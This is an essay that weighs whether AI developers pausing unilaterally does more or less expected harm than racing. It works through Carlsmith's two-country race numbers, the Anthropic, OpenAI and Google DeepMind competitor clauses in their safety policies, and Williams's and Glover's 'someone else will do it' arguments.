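The reduction claim is most accurate when a rival overtakes a developer that has paused, and then builds misaligned AI or uses obedient AI to seize power permanently. Someone else's AI does cause the catastrophe in these cases. But the asymmetry is about expected harm, and a mistake's expected harm is no smaller when somebody else is to blame for the result.

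Suppose someone leaves their front door unlocked and a thief takes the television. The thief is to blame, and without the thief there would have been no loss. But someone deciding whether to lock the door needs to know how much they are likely to lose by leaving it unlocked, which depends on how many thieves are around.

### Size, dependence and responsibility

People who say that undercaution is worse than overcaution may mean that it leads to larger losses, that it can cause a catastrophe on its own, or that it deserves more blame. The reduction claim doesn't support the first of these, because extinction is equally bad whether the AI belonged to a developer that rushed or to one that overtook a more careful competitor.

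The claim does show that overcaution leads to catastrophe only if someone else is still building, whereas a careless developer can destroy the world by itself. How much this lowers the expected harm from overcaution depends on how likely a reckless rival is. If a pause adds 20 percentage points of risk when there is such a rival, and there is a 10% chance of one, the pause adds 2 points on average. If the chance is 95%, it adds 19 points, almost as much as if the rival were certain to exist.

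How much difference undercaution makes also depends on what others would have done, though less obviously. If a careless developer destroys the world a month before an equally careless rival would have, its carelessness makes the world end a month sooner. The developer can cause the catastrophe alone, but its choice makes a large difference only if the others would have held back or built something safer.

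Tracing the harm to its source helps most in judging responsibility, since many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a blameless choice can still have a high expected harm.

### A race between two countries

In Carlsmith's hypothetical AI race, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country wins, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Stopping while the rival rushes therefore raises the risk by 10 percentage points, while rushing when the rival waits raises it by 40.

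Suppose rushing guarantees victory, and ignore who rules the world afterwards. If the rival rushes with probability *q*, your country faces a risk of 50% if it rushes and 10% + 50% × *q* if it stops. Rushing is therefore safer only if the rival is more than 80% likely to rush. When *q* is 50%, mistaken stopping adds 5 percentage points of risk on average and mistaken rushing adds 20. When *q* is 95%, they add 9.5 and 2, so stopping is the worse mistake even though the rival's AI does all the extra damage.

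Rushing might not guarantee victory. If your country had only an even chance of beating a rival that also rushed, the risk would be 55% when both rushed, and rushing would be safer only if *q* were above 89%.

Changing a single number can also reverse the verdict. In the table, the rival is 60% likely to rush, and rushing again guarantees victory.

| Change to the example | Risk if you rush | Risk if you stop | Rushing is safer if *q* is above |
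|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Your own AI carries a 30% risk | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| The rival's AI carries a 90% risk | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| The risk is 40% if neither rushes | 50% | 52% | 50% |

Your own AI's risk matters most for judging overcaution, because an overcautious country's AI would carry far less than a 50% risk. Suppose building it carried a 10% risk, the same as if both countries waited. Stopping would then leave the risk unchanged if the rival waited and raise it by 50 percentage points if the rival rushed. Overcaution would be by far the worse mistake, and all of that increase would come from a less careful actor's AI. The argument's premises 2 to 4 can therefore all be true while its conclusion is false.

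Caring about who rules afterwards makes rushing more attractive. If your country considered a future under the rival's rule half as good as one under its own, and a shared future halfway between the two, it would prefer to rush whenever the rival was more than 37% likely to rush.

### Why the race may be a stag hunt

Carlsmith thinks the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be closer to a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if they expect the other to help, and to hunt hares if they don't.

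If both countries in Carlsmith's race care mainly about survival, your country is safer waiting when the rival waits, since rushing would raise its risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. Both could keep waiting without a world government to force them, as long as each trusted the other to wait. But if each assumes the other will rush, both will rush, making both assumptions correct. Carlsmith therefore worries about leaders who treat it as obvious that their opponents will defect.

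A strong enough desire to win turns the race back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose your country sees no value in a future under its rival and values a shared future half as much as its own rule. If both wait, they have a 90% chance of the shared future, which is worth 45% of the best outcome to your country. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 50%, so your country would rush even if it were certain that the rival would not.

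The race could also be easier to stop than a stag hunt. Carlsmith notes that if your country rushes, it may add to the danger its rival creates by rushing. If both countries deployed their systems and each system could independently destroy the world, the risk would be 80% if both rushed and 60% if only the rival did. Your country should then wait whether or not the rival rushes.

### Choosing alone and choosing for everyone

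Unlike a lone developer, a body that binds all developers doesn't have to guess what rivals will do, since it decides for everyone. In Carlsmith's example, it would compare a race that carries a risk of at least 50% to a general slowdown that carries a risk of 10%, and the 80% threshold would be irrelevant.

The argument that "someone else will build it" can therefore justify one company's decision to continue, but it doesn't give a treaty organisation a reason to let every company continue. If that organisation were overcautious, nobody could overtake it, though its ban might last far too long. A national government is in between, because it can stop its own companies but not those abroad.

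A government in this position could pause while it tried to arrange a wider slowdown. Lifland (2026) recommends in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

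We can use Carlsmith's numbers to work out when such a pause would be worth trying. On those numbers, rushing immediately carries a 50% risk. Suppose that successful talks would lower the risk to 10%, and that failed talks would raise it to 55% by leaving your country with only an even chance of winning. Pausing to negotiate would then be safer than rushing if the talks had more than about an 11% chance of success. The threshold is low because success would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, while failure would add only 5.

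A pause might also change how likely the rival is to wait. Lifland expects it to help persuade China to wait. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, expects a pause by one company in today's politics to have the opposite effect. He thinks that the company would look alarmist, and that some competitors close behind would see an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and hire. These views are compatible, because the pause Lifland wants would bind all American companies, and a government can offer a rival government more than a company can.

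### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic faced the lone developer's choice when it wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, points out that this version already had an exception for an "extreme emergency", under which Anthropic might relax its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

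The second version, from October 2024, contained a wider exception. If another developer had reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge how dangerous the situation was, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

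In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly on the grounds that pausing alone could leave the world "less safe". In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It added that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards stronger models would need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers.

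The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic now undertakes to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up a large team of top researchers:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
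- **All its close competitors can make such an argument.** It will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out cases where competitors are close behind and can't show that their AI is safe. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic commits to burning a lead but not to dropping out of the race. It does say that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it explained in April that it had always been free to pause.

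The omitted situation looks much like the present one, since the leading American companies are only about a month apart, and it could soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which is meant to match the definition of "highly capable". Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

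Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety and security work could keep up. A company can therefore pause alone without having promised to. But this pause applies to release, so Anthropic can keep developing stronger models and need not fall behind in research.

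### The dispute over the change

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, argues that nobody can specify years in advance when pausing alone would do good, and that a company bound by a bad rule may have to make a sacrifice that helps no one. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because staff had a strong reason to find that a model was not dangerous if declaring it dangerous would force the company to stop.

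This second argument seems better to me because it doesn't require anyone to predict what rivals will do. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't want Anthropic to promise it beforehand.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred dropping the promise openly, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent.

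They also describe how Anthropic's starting point has changed. It used to begin with strong protections, which it might lower if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would give the same result if Anthropic knew exactly what its competitors were doing, but it often won't, so the starting point may determine how strong its protections are.

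The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep the promise, but he objects that it made the promise and benefited from it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Yet Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. He thinks this would have looked as if the company had accidentally sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

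Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic can now reach a dangerous level first. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had already reached that level, or nearly had. The company could then say that its own AI added little to a danger someone else had created. If Anthropic gets there first, its own AI is the new danger, and the possibility that a rival will follow doesn't make that AI any safer. Anthropic can then justify continuing only by predicting that the rival would have done worse.

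He predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals as an excuse to continue, almost no matter how great the risk became. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The release pause in November might become such a case, but by early December it had lasted less than a week.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model with "High" capabilities. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. But the framework has a clause about competitors, and *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company's announcement that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

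OpenAI set conditions on using this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's current position because it applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous.

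Google DeepMind adopted a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that whether it followed the framework's protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

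OpenAI has since slowed down alone, at least briefly, though it could have cited its competitors as a reason to continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's two-week training pause in August 2026 partly to early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

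These clauses suit a stag hunt fairly well, because a company that would hold back if others did can say so in advance. But if each company waits for the others to strengthen their safeguards first, none of them has to start. The companies also can't easily see one another's unreleased models. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether its own conditions apply and will have to use its judgement.

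### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

That judgement may not be impartial. The leaders of an AI company have chosen to build AI, know their own precautions better than anyone else's, and may become very rich if they continue. All of this gives them reasons to believe that the world is safer with them in the race.

Suppose each country's AI in Carlsmith's example actually carries a 60% risk. Neither country can then lower the risk by rushing, however likely the other is to rush. But if each believes that its own AI carries only a 20% risk and its rival's carries 60%, each will think rushing is safer if the other is more than 20% likely to rush. Both will then probably race, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it had no choice.

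The argument can still be true of a particular developer. Developers differ in how careful they are, and if one is much safer than the rest, its departure could do great harm. But a reckless developer can make the same argument just as sincerely, so sincerity is no evidence that it is true, and outsiders need an independent measure of how much safer one developer is than another. One such measure, the AI Safety Index of July 2025, put Anthropic and OpenAI only a fraction of a grade apart.

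Staying in the race can also increase the risk that the argument takes as given. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy by describing a scenario in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no further risk. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that although a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a careful developer makes its rivals hurry, its own decision to compete causes some of the danger from their AI.

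Amodei answers that influence on other companies can outweigh acceleration. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. This is plausible, and the effect may be strong, but Amodei is not a neutral witness because he runs Anthropic.

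Amodei has also changed his mind about speed. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that refusing to build AI either denies people its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that developers must now slow down. By November he was proposing laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. So someone can accept that a careful developer should stay in the race and still think the developer should go more slowly.

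Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Lifland doubts that a slowdown within the United States would be long enough. He thinks alignment needs many more years of work, far longer than the American lead over China, so getting the risk very low probably requires an international agreement.

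If a developer says it races only because others would overtake it, it should welcome a law or treaty that stops them all, so its attitude to such rules is a reasonable test of whether it means what it says. Williams and Freund think that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. Amodei's later proposals are a step in that direction. A developer that blames the race while opposing any workable rule to end it probably has some other reason for racing.

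### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the same excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but his colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory. The job will go to another man, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

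If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job, because he would support his family and slow the research down. Williams thought this answer ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves. George's objection to weapons research is also one of the convictions he has built his life around. Telling him to give it up whenever someone worse would take the job treats his actions as merely a way to make up for what other people do.

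A company that drops out of the AI race could reason like George. Carlsmith mentions as one possible motive that a developer might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. This supports an asymmetry in responsibility, because the developer that builds the fatal system kills everyone, while the one that dropped out fails to prevent it.

But the developer that drops out for this reason may have to accept a higher risk of extinction. In Carlsmith's original example, stopping while the rival rushes adds 10 percentage points to that risk, or 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. A developer can coherently say that it should refuse anyway, but it can't cite that refusal as evidence that overcaution does less expected harm.

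Williams didn't think personal responsibility always outweighed consequences. In another of his examples, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but he was troubled by the idea that this was obvious. A difference of 800 million expected deaths is far larger than the one Jim faces, but also far less certain, since Jim can see the captives and the gunmen.

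Governments have a weaker claim to George's defence than private citizens do. A chemist has no special duty to stop other people's weapons research, but a government has a duty to protect its population. If it knew that an unnecessary pause would let a hostile state build dangerous AI first, it could not excuse itself by blaming that state.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is also a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. Another is the argument that Britain might as well sell arms to South Africa because France would otherwise. Glover was more sympathetic than Williams to judging actions by their consequences, and he accepted that such arguments can sometimes be sound. But the person using one has to be right that someone else will do the same thing,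 and has to count the side effects, including the example set for others.

A person may instead say that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, each has clearly harmed someone. If each takes one bean from every plate, the whole village still goes hungry, but no villager can notice what any one bandit has done. Glover concluded that a share of a large harm counts even when nobody can detect that share.

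People who work at AI companies can make both excuses. In October 2026, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. A researcher who stays might reply that a more eager replacement would take the job, or that one person makes no difference to a company of thousands.

The second reply fails for the same reason as the bandits' excuse. The first reply needs an estimate of how much worse the replacement would be. Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, and the replacement's would lower it by 0.01. Leaving would then add 0.01 points of risk. Nobody could measure that increase, but it equals 800,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. However, the researcher may also help the company build more capable AI, recruit other people or persuade the public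 that it is safe. If those effects add over 0.01 points more risk than the replacement's would, leaving lowers the risk.

The comparison with George is imperfect because he would be doing research that he thinks nobody should do, whereas a safety researcher may be doing work the world needs inside an organisation that is also creating the danger. A researcher whose methods are useful to every developer has a better reason to stay than one who mainly makes a single company's products easier to sell. The researcher with widely useful methods might also be able to do the same work at a university or an independent institute, though probably with less access to the most capable models.

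Leaving publicly can do more than leaving quietly. If rivals respond when recruits tell them why they chose Anthropic, as Amodei says they do, an employer may also respond when staff explain why they resigned. The side effects Glover describes would then favour leaving, even if the company quickly filled each job.

Bengio also addressed many people at once, which changes the calculation much as a treaty does for companies. A company can easily replace one safety researcher, but it would struggle to replace most of them. It might have to slow down, or governments might take the mass departure as a warning. But if it hired less worried people and carried on at the same speed, the departures would have made a leading developer less careful.
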